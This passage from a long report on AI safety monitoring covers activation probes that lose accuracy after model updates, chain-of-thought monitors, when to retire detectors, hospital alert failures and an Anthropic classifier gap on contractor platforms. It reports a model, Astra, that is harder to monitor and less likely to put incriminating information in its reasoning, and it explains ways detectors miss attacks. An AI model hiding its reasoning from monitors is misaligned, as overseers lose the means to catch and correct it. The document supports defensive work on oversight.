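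Distillation changed the probes' false alarm rate at the default threshold more than it changed their ranking of prompts. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. On the same test set, ROC-AUC changed by only −1.5 to +4.2 points. An operator who checked only ROC-AUC would have approved these probes and then received many more false alarms.

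Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more damage. He trained probes for four tasks on two models, froze them, and tested them after twelve kinds of update, at six layers and with five random seeds. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and fine-tuning with LoRA, the method AdaptiveGuard uses. ROC-AUC fell by at least 5 points in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests after quantization, in 43% after LoRA, and in 54% after LoRA on a quantized model.

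| What the probe detects | Median change in ROC-AUC | Median change in recall at a 1% false positive rate | Tests with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −8.9 points | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | −2.4 points | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | −1.4 points | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | −0.5 points | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

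The probe in the last row and Tsatsos both used XSTest, and their results agree where they overlap. The results also suggest that Tsatsos happened to choose an unusually stable task. For rare failures, the recall column matters most, because operators need a low false positive rate. The high-stakes probe lost only 1.4 points of ROC-AUC but almost 12 points of recall, although its test prompts were synthetic. All the medians include the nearly harmless quantization updates, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger than they show.

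Duan recovered most of the lost performance by retraining the probes on the updated models' activations. The fine-tuned models still contained the information, but the probes' old weights no longer detected it. Realigning the activations, which needs no labels, repaired all 111 stale cases in a targeted test.

### Google's production probes for Gemini

If an operator has to train a new probe for each model, the probe's design affects both its accuracy on unfamiliar traffic and the resources needed for each replacement. Kramár and colleagues compared designs on different kinds of input but kept the monitored Gemini model the same, so their results don't show whether a probe would still work after the model was updated. Besides the very long prompts described earlier, they tested conversations that become harmful over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a model had rewritten as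 stories.

| Detector | Missed, long prompts | Missed, several turns | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, stories | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
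| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 1.7% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. A short attack therefore keeps its high score however much harmless code surrounds it. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, produced a similar design that also uses the highest scores in a prompt. The moving-average probe missed few attacks, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it is unsuitable for use alone.

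Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed its main weakness but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and an operator would have to pay that again for each new model. The rolling-window probe reached a similar overall error after training only on short prompts, so it is the better choice for a developer that releases models often.

Kramár and colleagues advise choosing the architecture carefully before spending much effort on random seeds, and training on varied kinds of data. They also recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. None of these methods significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

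Activations stored on disk make it quick to test new probe designs, but they lose most of their value when the model changes, because a new probe needs the new model's activations. An operator should therefore keep the labelled prompts as well, to run through the new model.

### Monitors that read a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text for signs that the model is doing something its developer has forbidden. The monitor depends on the model writing those signs down, and further training can change whether the model does so. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

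OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI is concerned that such models could evade monitoring, largely because of tests in which it instructed the model to do so. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

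OpenAI kept the monitors as an additional layer of protection and relies mainly on training the model to behave well. It also extended monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. Keeping a weakened detector as a secondary safeguard is sensible while it still catches some failures, but its flags become harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor's recall had fallen from 80% to 40%, the number of flags would also have halved. OpenAI reports better behaviour in separate alignment tests too, so Astra may really behave better, but the flag count alone isn't enough to show this.

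Retraining can repair a probe if the activations still contain the information, but it can't repair a reasoning monitor if the model no longer writes that information in its chain of thought. The operator then needs other evidence, such as the model's actions or activations. OpenAI also calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear Astra's architecture will set a precedent that eventually leads to models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

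### Revalidating at every release

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining classifiers with every model update, while Duan recommends revalidating them by default after fine-tuning. The evidence from real updates favours revalidation, since many probes survive and retraining those would waste labels and time. It makes sense to check after quantization too, because the test is cheap and a few probes did fail. For a probe that reads prompts, the operator can proceed as follows:

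1. Run the frozen regression set through the old and new models, and score both sets of activations with the old probe at its current threshold.
2. Compare recall for each class of failure, and list the negative flips among real failures.
3. If the probe still ranks failures above harmless items, reset the threshold. If it doesn't, realign the activations or retrain the probe, and repeat the test.
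4. Make a shadow run on current traffic before the probe starts to block anything.

With stored failures, this check takes much less work than a live audit, but measuring false alarms takes more prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless prompts would produce about 10 false alarms, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Testing a probe that reads answers requires new answers from the new model, and people may have to repeat the labelling. Testing a reasoning monitor requires tasks where the operator can independently establish whether the model misbehaved.

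If the successor probe isn't ready, the safest option is to delay the release or keep the old model in service for the riskiest uses. Otherwise, a text classifier can take over, since it doesn't depend on the new model's activations. By Google's figures, using Flash alone as the classifier would cost about 50 times as much as combining it with a probe, so an operator might use a text classifier alone only for a short time or for high-risk traffic.

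Adapting the old probe may also provide temporary monitoring. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a linear map between two models' activations. With this map, a probe trained on one small model was about as accurate on a second model as a probe trained there directly. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each item by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference prompts. The new model only has to process the same reference prompts, which need no labels. On one safety dataset, ROC-AUC was 94.9% when they trained and tested the probe on the same model and 86.4% when they moved it to another. The method sometimes failed even though the new model still contained the relevant information, so an adapted probe needs the same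 test on labelled data as any other probe.

An operator who keeps a weakened probe running can lower its threshold and send the extra flags to reviewers instead of blocking those requests. In Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe alone selects which exchanges a stronger classifier checks. A weakened probe shouldn't have this role, because the stronger classifier would never score the attacks that the probe missed.

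## What retirement does to the detection of rare failures

A new detector can catch more failures in total than the old one and still miss nearly all failures of one rare kind, as negative flips show. To see which failures would go undetected if the old detector were retired, the operator needs its unique coverage, the set of failures that only it catches among the active detectors.

### A worked example of unique coverage

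Suppose a service has 10,000 failures a year, 10 of them rare and severe. The new detector catches 97% of common failures and 10% of rare ones. The old detector catches 60% of common failures and 90% of rare ones. The operator runs both and acts when either fires. If their errors are independent within each kind of failure, both miss a common failure with probability 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012, and both miss a rare one with probability 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09.

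| Kind | Failures a year | Caught with both running | Caught by the new detector alone | Lost by retiring the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,990 | 9,870.1 (98.8%) | 9,690.3 (97.0%) | 179.8 |
| Rare | 10 | 9.1 (91%) | 1.0 (10%) | 8.1 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,879.2 (98.8%) | 9,691.3 (96.9%) | 187.9 |

Retiring the old detector lowers total recall by 1.9 percentage points and recall on rare failures by 81 points. About 96% of the failures that only the old detector catches are common ones, so an operator who counts these failures still has to count the rare ones separately. If a common failure costs $10,000 and a rare one $10 million, missing the 180 common failures costs $1.8 million a year, and missing the rare ones, about 8 a year, costs $81 million.

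An alarm on the overall error rate, such as DDM, would miss this loss. Ranking detectors separately for each class would help only if someone had already defined the rare class.

### How correlated errors change the result

Detectors that learned from similar data tend to miss the same items. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of failures that two detectors miss, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

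share both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The old detector's unique coverage is the share of failures that the new one misses minus the share that both miss. If two detectors each have 90% recall and their errors are independent, both miss the same 1% of failures and each has a unique coverage of 9%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss rises to 5.5% and unique coverage falls to 4.5%. With a correlation of 1, unique coverage is zero and either detector is redundant.

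In the worked example, the correlation between the two detectors' errors strongly affects how many common failures only the old detector catches, but it has little effect for rare failures. The new detector misses about 300 common failures, and the old one might catch anywhere from none to all of them. The old detector catches nine in ten rare failures and the new one catches one in ten, so between eight and nine in ten are caught by the old detector alone. If the old detector caught none of the 300, retiring it would lower total recall only from 97.0% to 96.9%, but rare recall would still fall from 90% to 10%. Greater overlap on common failures makes the old detector look more redundant, even though it still catches eight rare failures that the new one misses.

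Research suggests that operators who use language models as judges should expect correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so replacing two weak judges with two strong ones may reduce their errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

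It is less clear whether choosing models from different families helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were more correlated among models with shared characteristics. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and could not distinguish models of the same family from others. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the method.

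The way an operator combines detectors also affects which rare failures are caught. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, and the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A majority vote discards a correct answer when most models are wrong, but a safety system that acts when any detector fires would still catch a failure that only one detector flags.

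Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions, where two models can be wrong in different ways. Two yes-or-no detectors that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the operator needs to know how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that adapts easily to this case, becoming the number of real failures that both detectors miss divided by the number that at least one misses. For two detectors with 90% recall, this ratio would be 5.3% if their errors were independent and 38% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

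### Why silence is weak evidence

Operators often retire detectors that have stopped matching anything, as ClamAV does with old signatures. By the rule of three, if a detector matches none of n randomly chosen items, the 95% upper bound on the share p of items that would trigger it is about 3/n. The probability of no matches is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

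When a detector finds no matches in a million items, the upper bound on the match rate is still 3 per million, or 3,000 in a billion. A service that handles a million items a day reaches a billion in under three years. The bound covers only failures that the detector can catch, so if its recall is 50%, there could be 6,000 failures in the billion. The bound also assumes that future traffic will resemble the sample, but attackers can change what they send so that it doesn't.

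Old threats can return after months of inactivity. In January 2021, police in several countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malware. By November, Emotet was spreading again. A detector with no matches for ten months could easily have looked obsolete, although the revived malware may have differed enough to get past some old signatures. Other threats are seasonal. Scams that imitate a tax office are most useful to criminals when people are filing returns, so six months without a match is a poor reason to retire a detector for them.

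A detector can also have few matches because it deters attackers. If a method fails every time, attackers will probably stop using it, and the detector's match count would be close to zero even though it was still preventing harm. Attackers may try the method again after the operator retires the detector.

People who aren't attackers can also learn to avoid setting off an alert. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert about treating sinusitis that first ran silently and then appeared on clinicians' screens. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% in the silent period to 30% in the visible one. The visible alert also fired less often over time, perhaps because clinicians had learned what it would flag. Some other change between the two periods could explain the improvement,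 but the use of supportive care, a comparison measure, hardly changed. A falling match count may therefore mean that a detector is working, and switching it off could undo the improvement.

### Detectors that are silent because they are broken

There are well-documented cases of hospital computer alerts that stopped working without anyone noticing. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert recommended a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that often affects the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert.

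The alert kept firing for patients whose records had the old code, so its count fell only gradually as new patients replaced them. Observers could reasonably have thought that fewer patients needed the test. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to fire for several test patients while he was demonstrating the system. Over the whole period, the alert had fired 23,519 times, against an expected 33,293.

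The team then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had malfunctioned for 850 days. Somebody had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, without specifying which values should match, so the rule could never be true. Wright and colleagues estimate that 176,708 alerts failed to fire, although one child could account for many of them. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four kept firing, which suggested that two-year-olds still needed testing.

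Malfunctions that produced too many alerts were found much faster than silent faults, which persisted for years because no user could see them. After a software upgrade, for example, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy, and many users reported the problem immediately.

In a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers had experienced at least one malfunction in clinical decision support. The respondents volunteered from a mailing list, so the true share may be lower. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from several healthcare organisations, including alerts that failed to fire.

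Before treating an absence of alerts as evidence that there are no failures, an operator should send a known failure through the current system and check that the detector flags it. A stored record of an amiodarone patient with the old code would have been a poor test, because it would have triggered the alert even while the alert was failing for every new patient.

### How many test cases are enough

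One successful test shows that a detector is running, but showing that its recall is high takes many more. If the true recall is R, the probability of catching n independent cases in a row is Rⁿ. With 29 cases and a recall of 90%, that probability is just under 5%, so 29 catches without a miss support a recall of at least 90% at 95% confidence.

| Recall supported at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
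|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

At 10 rare failures a year, collecting 29 would take about three years and collecting 299 about thirty, even if somebody found every one. A detector with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing the test by catching all 29, so a single miss doesn't show that recall is below 90%.

Much smaller tests can expose a bad successor. The new detector in the worked example has a recall of 10% on rare failures, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching three in a row. Testing it on three stored cases would almost certainly have revealed the gap. A tiny test on each rare kind of failure is therefore worth running, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of high recall.

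### Bias in stored and synthetic cases

These calculations assume that the test cases are a representative sample of future failures, but each common source of cases is biased in a different way. An archive of past catches contains only failures that earlier detectors caught. If the old detector supplied the whole archive, it will score 100% because none of its misses are included. The new detector's score may also be too high, because the archive lacks failures that are hard for both detectors to catch.

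Red-team archives, which hold attacks by people the operator asked to break the system, can have the opposite bias. Testers work against the detector in service and have most reason to save the attacks that succeed. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts and the old detector stops 900. On an archive of the 100 successes, the old detector has a recall of 0%, so a new one that catches 30 of them looks far better. On all 1,000 attempts, the old detector's recall is 90% and the new one's is unknown. Saving the failed attempts too would largely fix this, but the archive would still reflect what the testers were asked to try.

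An operator can generate as many synthetic cases as it likes, but they may have little variety. Suppose a language model writes 300 test attacks by rewording 10 originals. If all versions of an original succeed or fail together, the test has only 10 independent cases, and catching all 300 attacks supports a claim of only about 74% recall. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, for example, 3,000 attacks came from 76 texts. A detector can also do well on synthetic cases because it trained on similar output from the same generator.

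It helps to report results separately for each source and to count distinct attack methods as well as individual prompts. If a detector catches every synthetic case but misses two of the five real ones, the operator should give the real cases more weight, even though five is a very small sample.

### Estimating failures that both detectors miss

Capture-recapture can estimate how many failures nobody has found. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and tag n₁ of them, release them, later catch n₂, and see how many of the second group have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in a large body of software. If n₁₂ is the number caught both times, the simplest estimate of the total, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is

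N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Two detectors that run on the same traffic can serve as the two catches. Suppose reviewers confirm 50 failures flagged by one detector and 40 flagged by the other, including 20 flagged by both. The estimated total is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. Together the detectors found 50 + 40 − 20 = 70, so they missed about 30. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the same calculation for two factory inspectors who check the same products.

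The estimate assumes that every failure is equally easy to catch and that a catch by one detector doesn't make a catch by the other more likely. Shared blind spots break these assumptions and make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 failures and the detectors catch 50 and 40 as before, but the same failures are easy for both, so both catch 30 of them. Together they have caught 60 and missed 40. The formula gives a total of about 67, so the operator would think that only about 7 were missed.

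In the extreme case, both detectors miss an entire category of failure. Adding 500 such failures to the traffic would change none of the three counts, so the estimate would stay the same. It is therefore safest to treat the estimate as a rough lower bound, and two language-model judges are a poor pair for producing it. Detectors that specialise in different failures can make the estimate too high, because they catch few of the same failures.

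A random audit is a much better second source, because an item's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on how hard it is to detect. But audits find very few rare failures, as the earlier figures showed. The method also works badly on small numbers. In the worked example, the two detectors would have no rare catches in common in about 39% of years, and the formula would then divide by zero.

### The break-even rate

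When a failure is too rare for anyone to estimate its frequency, the operator can still calculate how often it would have to occur for the old detector to pay for itself. Suppose keeping the old detector costs $70,000 a year and the failure would cost $10 million. As in the worked example, the chance that the old detector catches the failure and the new one misses it is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

break-even rate = annual cost / (cost per failure × chance of a unique catch)

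= 70,000 / (10,000,000 × 0.81) = 0.0086 a year

The detector is worth keeping if the failure happens more often than about once in 116 years. After ten years without a case, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3 failures a year, which is 35 times the break-even rate. The operator would need about 347 years without a case to show with the same confidence that the detector wasn't worth keeping.

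The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumption changed | Keeping pays if the failure comes more than once in |
|---|---|
| None | 116 years |
| The failure costs $1 million | 12 years |
| The failure costs $100 million | 1,157 years |
| The new detector catches 70% of rare failures | 39 years |
| False alarms cost users another $50,000 a year | 68 years |

Correlation between the detectors' errors makes little difference here, because the chance of a unique catch must lie between 0.80 and 0.90, and the answer varies only from 114 to 129 years across that range. Improving the new detector makes much more difference, so an operator who can find enough examples of the rare failure should compare the cost of retraining with the cost of keeping the old detector indefinitely.

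### How guessed harm can justify keeping everything

The break-even calculation is easy to abuse. If somebody raises the assumed cost of the failure to $10 billion, keeping the detector pays even if the failure happens only once in about 116,000 years, and no operator could have enough records to show that it is rarer than that. The same argument would justify keeping any detector with some chance of catching a failure that the others miss. Fifty such detectors would cost $3.5 million a year, and the operator might prevent more harm by spending that money elsewhere.

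An operator can partly check its guesses about how often rare failures happen by considering all its detectors together. Suppose it keeps 50 detectors, each aimed at a different $10 million failure, because it believes each failure happens at least once in 116 years. Together, these claims imply a failure about every 2.3 years. With 90% recall, the detectors should have caught about 3.9 failures in a decade. If the claims were right and the detectors worked, the chance of catching none in that time would be only about 2%, so an operator that has caught none has probably set the rates too high overall. This doesn't identify which of the 50 detectors to retire, and deterrence could also explain why none were caught, but it is a reason to review the guesses.

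It also helps to set the harm figures before discussing any particular detector and to use the same figures for all of them. Otherwise, someone who wants to keep a detector can choose figures that justify keeping it.

### Alert fatigue

The better argument for removal is that false alarms can make reviewers miss failures that other detectors have flagged. Suppose reviewers act correctly on 80% of real flags while both detectors run, and on 90% after the operator retires the noisy old one. In the worked example, the share of all failures stopped would rise from 79% to 87%, but the share of rare failures stopped would still fall from 73% to 9%, because reviewers can't act on failures that no detector flags.

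Retiring a detector can prevent more failures than it lets through if the same reviewers also handle other detectors' flags. Retirement would lose about 6.4 rare catches a year. If the other detectors flag 200 failures of similar severity in that time, and the lighter workload raises the reviewers' success rate from 80% to 90%, they would catch 20 more. An operator who counted only the old detector's unique coverage would keep it and end up with a larger number of severe failures. This argument doesn't apply to a detector that blocks requests automatically, since no reviewer has to read its flags.

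It is uncertain how far removing alerts improves attention. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and a further 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders they had already received for the same patient that year.

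This was an observational study, so clinicians who received more reminders may have received less relevant ones or had more complicated patients. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple account of overload either. Ancker and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found no relation between the number of alerts and how often clinicians override them.

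Ancker and colleagues also followed clinicians' responses to six new reminders, and acceptance did not show the steady decline they had expected to see if people simply got used to an alert. This suggests removing repeated alerts before removing old detectors. A safety team could group flags about the same user or attack, which would shorten the queue without losing any unique coverage.

When alarms become too great a burden, staff may switch them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts. Staff ignored alarms and in some cases deliberately disabled them. *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that physicians at every hospital in the study had earlier asked for all alerts to be turned off. A hospital that refuses to remove any alerts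 can therefore lose all of them, including the few that doctors would have wanted to keep.

### What hospitals learned from removing alerts

An alert is not safe to remove just because clinicians often override it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions, sampled from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. About 68% of the overrides were appropriate. In the other 158, clinicians dismissed warnings about drug combinations that increased the patient's risk of harms such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Removing those warnings would have reduced overrides without reducing the risk to patients.

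Experts also disagree about which alerts are safe to remove. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists about 24 drug-interaction alerts that accounted for 72% of drug-interaction overrides in a hospital. There was no alert that all 24 respondents agreed the hospital could safely turn off everywhere. The most support for turning off any one alert was 13 of 24, barely a majority.

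Respondents' reasons explain some of the disagreement. They often wanted to remove an alert because its content was well known, but a specialist's knowledge doesn't protect a patient whose doctor works in another field. Patient monitoring also varied across the hospital. An operator of safety detectors could make a similar mistake by retiring a detector because one product has other protection, even though a second product relies on that detector.

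*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in which 24 participants reviewed 84 of the centre's 419 alerts one at a time. They checked each alert's logic and history, a sample of cases and the medical evidence. They turned off 10 alerts, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged. The changes removed about 71,000 of 488,000 weekly firings, and a single unnecessary alert accounted for 57% of that reduction.

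These results suggest that an operator can get much of the benefit by removing or fixing a few very noisy detectors, while keeping the quiet ones that may catch rare failures. Vanderbilt's selection method encouraged this by scoring alerts higher for review the more often they fired, and by counting each interruption that a clinician dismissed ten times as much as a firing. Selecting by match counts, as ClamAV does, leads to removing quiet signatures instead, although they add very little to anyone's review queue.

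McCoy and colleagues measured how often alerts fired, not harm to patients, so it is unclear whether any of the 10 removals led to a missed problem. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre that averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre cut the number by 75%, and acceptance improved. That would leave about 12 alerts per admission, enough to include the roughly 4 that were clinically significant, but the paper also doesn't establish whether the centre kept those 4.

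Even studies of whether prescribing alerts work seldom measure harm to patients. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, 10 of 13 randomised trials and 48 of 56 before-and-after studies reported no patient outcomes. Most of the evidence is about what doctors prescribed, which is easier to count. Hospitals therefore have little evidence that an alert prevents rare harms, or that removing it is safe.

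A trial can test removal directly. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* describes a randomised trial on 18 wards in Melbourne, where staff reduced or stopped the use of alarms meant to prevent falls. The trial covered 157,037 occupied bed days, and its main clinical outcome was the rate of falls. This design suits a fairly common harm, but if a failure occurred once in a million bed days, a trial of that size would have only about a 15% chance of including even one.

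Alerts that were never about safety are much easier to remove. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that dropped two types of alert after a survey of its doctors. One warned that the hospital would receive less money for prescriptions with many drugs, and the other identified a drug as powerful without requiring any action. A safety team can look for similar cases, such as flags tied to a lapsed policy that no reviewer has ever had to act on.

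When a detector catches rare failures that other detectors miss, narrowing it is often better than retiring it or keeping it unchanged. Vanderbilt's staff replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading, which kept the information without interrupting anyone. The operator in the worked example could similarly let the old detector flag only the rare kind of failure, if its output distinguishes that kind from the rest. The detector would then miss about 180 common failures it now catches each year but keep the 8 rare catches, and reviewers would no longer see its false alarms about common failures.

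## Approving, recording and reversing a retirement

Even when an operator has a good reason to retire a detector, switching it off can leave a product with nothing else that catches the same failures. A careful operator first lists where every detector runs, then names an owner, records the reason, checks what else catches the same failures, gets independent approval, warns anyone who depends on the detector, and runs a trial. The operator also keeps a copy of the detector and tests that it can be switched back on.

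### An inventory of detectors and routes

The inventory needs a separate entry for each detector on each route by which traffic reaches the monitored system. A company's public app, API, staff tools and contractors' platform are four routes, even if they all use the same model. Each entry should give the detector's version and threshold, whether it blocks or only flags, and who reads its flags. It should also name any retired detector whose work this one took over, because retiring this one too would leave that work undone.

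Configuration files are a poor source for this list because they record what engineers intended, which may differ from what is running. It is safer to send a known failure through every route and check that the detector fires and the flag reaches a reviewer. An entry that nobody has tested this way should count as unknown.

### Anthropic's contractor gap

Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report of August 14, 2026, that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run for about 11 months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026, The Next Web) reports that the gap affected all traffic through these platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

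The contractors' traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the classifiers' blocking and their logging. This was a gap in coverage rather than a planned retirement, because Anthropic hadn't weighed the classifiers' value on this route and decided to do without them. The traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so nobody could have found the problem from the classifiers' own records. Finding out what had got through meant going back to the raw transcripts.

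Counting flags on each route might have exposed the gap within days. The route carried about 400,000 exchanges a day. In a shadow run, Anthropic's newer classifiers would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, the route should have produced about 200 flags a day, but it produced none. Contractors' conversations differ from ordinary traffic, so 200 is only a rough guide, but zero would have been implausible.

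Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026. Most of the contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the models, instead of only rating fixed answers.

To review the damage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and look for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and deliberate red-teaming accounted for 378 more. That leaves 62, a small number among 133 million exchanges. But the review was also a detector, and its recall is unknown. Constantin describes it as covering what people wrote, not what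 the models answered, so someone who disguised a request well enough could have got a dangerous answer without being counted.

In its section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's August Risk Report also corrects the February 2026 report's risk rating from very low to low, as the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This correction is separate from the better-publicised rise, also from very low to low, in Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models. The February report already had a heading for changes to safeguards since the previous report, at least for novel weapons, but such a heading can only include changes that somebody knows about.

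According to thezvi, Anthropic's main concern about the gap is that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere. The same report gives some reason to think so, as it describes filters that should have removed certain transcripts from the training data but were misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. In both contractor cases, people reached a model by a route without classifiers, so improving the classifiers' recall would not have helped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a partial remedy for its own staff, which is to build controls that stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

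### The written case for removal

Once the inventory is reliable, each detector needs an owner who is responsible for it on every route. It is best to name a role as well as a person, because people change jobs. The owner must also notice when the detector stops flagging anything, because nobody else is likely to.

The owner then writes down the reason for the retirement. Elastic requires a short reason for each rule it deprecates, but a safety detector needs a fuller record that someone can check later. A successor should be able to tell from the record alone what the decision relied on and when it stops being valid, which they couldn't learn from "low value" or "noisy". For example, the owner could write, "Retire detector 12 on the public app. Detector 31 caught all 59 of its stored cases. Restore detector 12 if detector 31 is retired or misses any case of this kind."

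The figures in this record come from the coverage check. The operator runs the stored failures through the remaining detectors to measure the unique coverage of the one it wants to retire. It has to do this separately for each kind of failure and each route. It should also list the kinds of failure with fewer than three stored cases, because the check provides almost no evidence about those. The operator should take overlapping detectors through the process one at a time. Otherwise, two teams could each retire a detector in the same week, each citing the other team's detector as the reason.

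The approver should be someone who doesn't benefit from the money saved by retiring the detector. A product manager whose budget pays for the detector, and whose users complain about its false alarms, has reason to want it gone and may never see the failures it prevents. But an approver who is blamed for misses and never for false alarms will refuse almost every removal, so the request should include the expense and false alarms that come with keeping the detector, as well as the expected losses from retiring it.

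Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, only partly separates these roles. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on whether its assessment is adequate. They then share the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The chief executive is responsible for costs and revenue as well as safety, so the officer is the more independent of the two. The policy adds some outside checks, such as a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously and a roughly yearly third-party review, which covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

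### Notice to dependants and the closure of Perspective API

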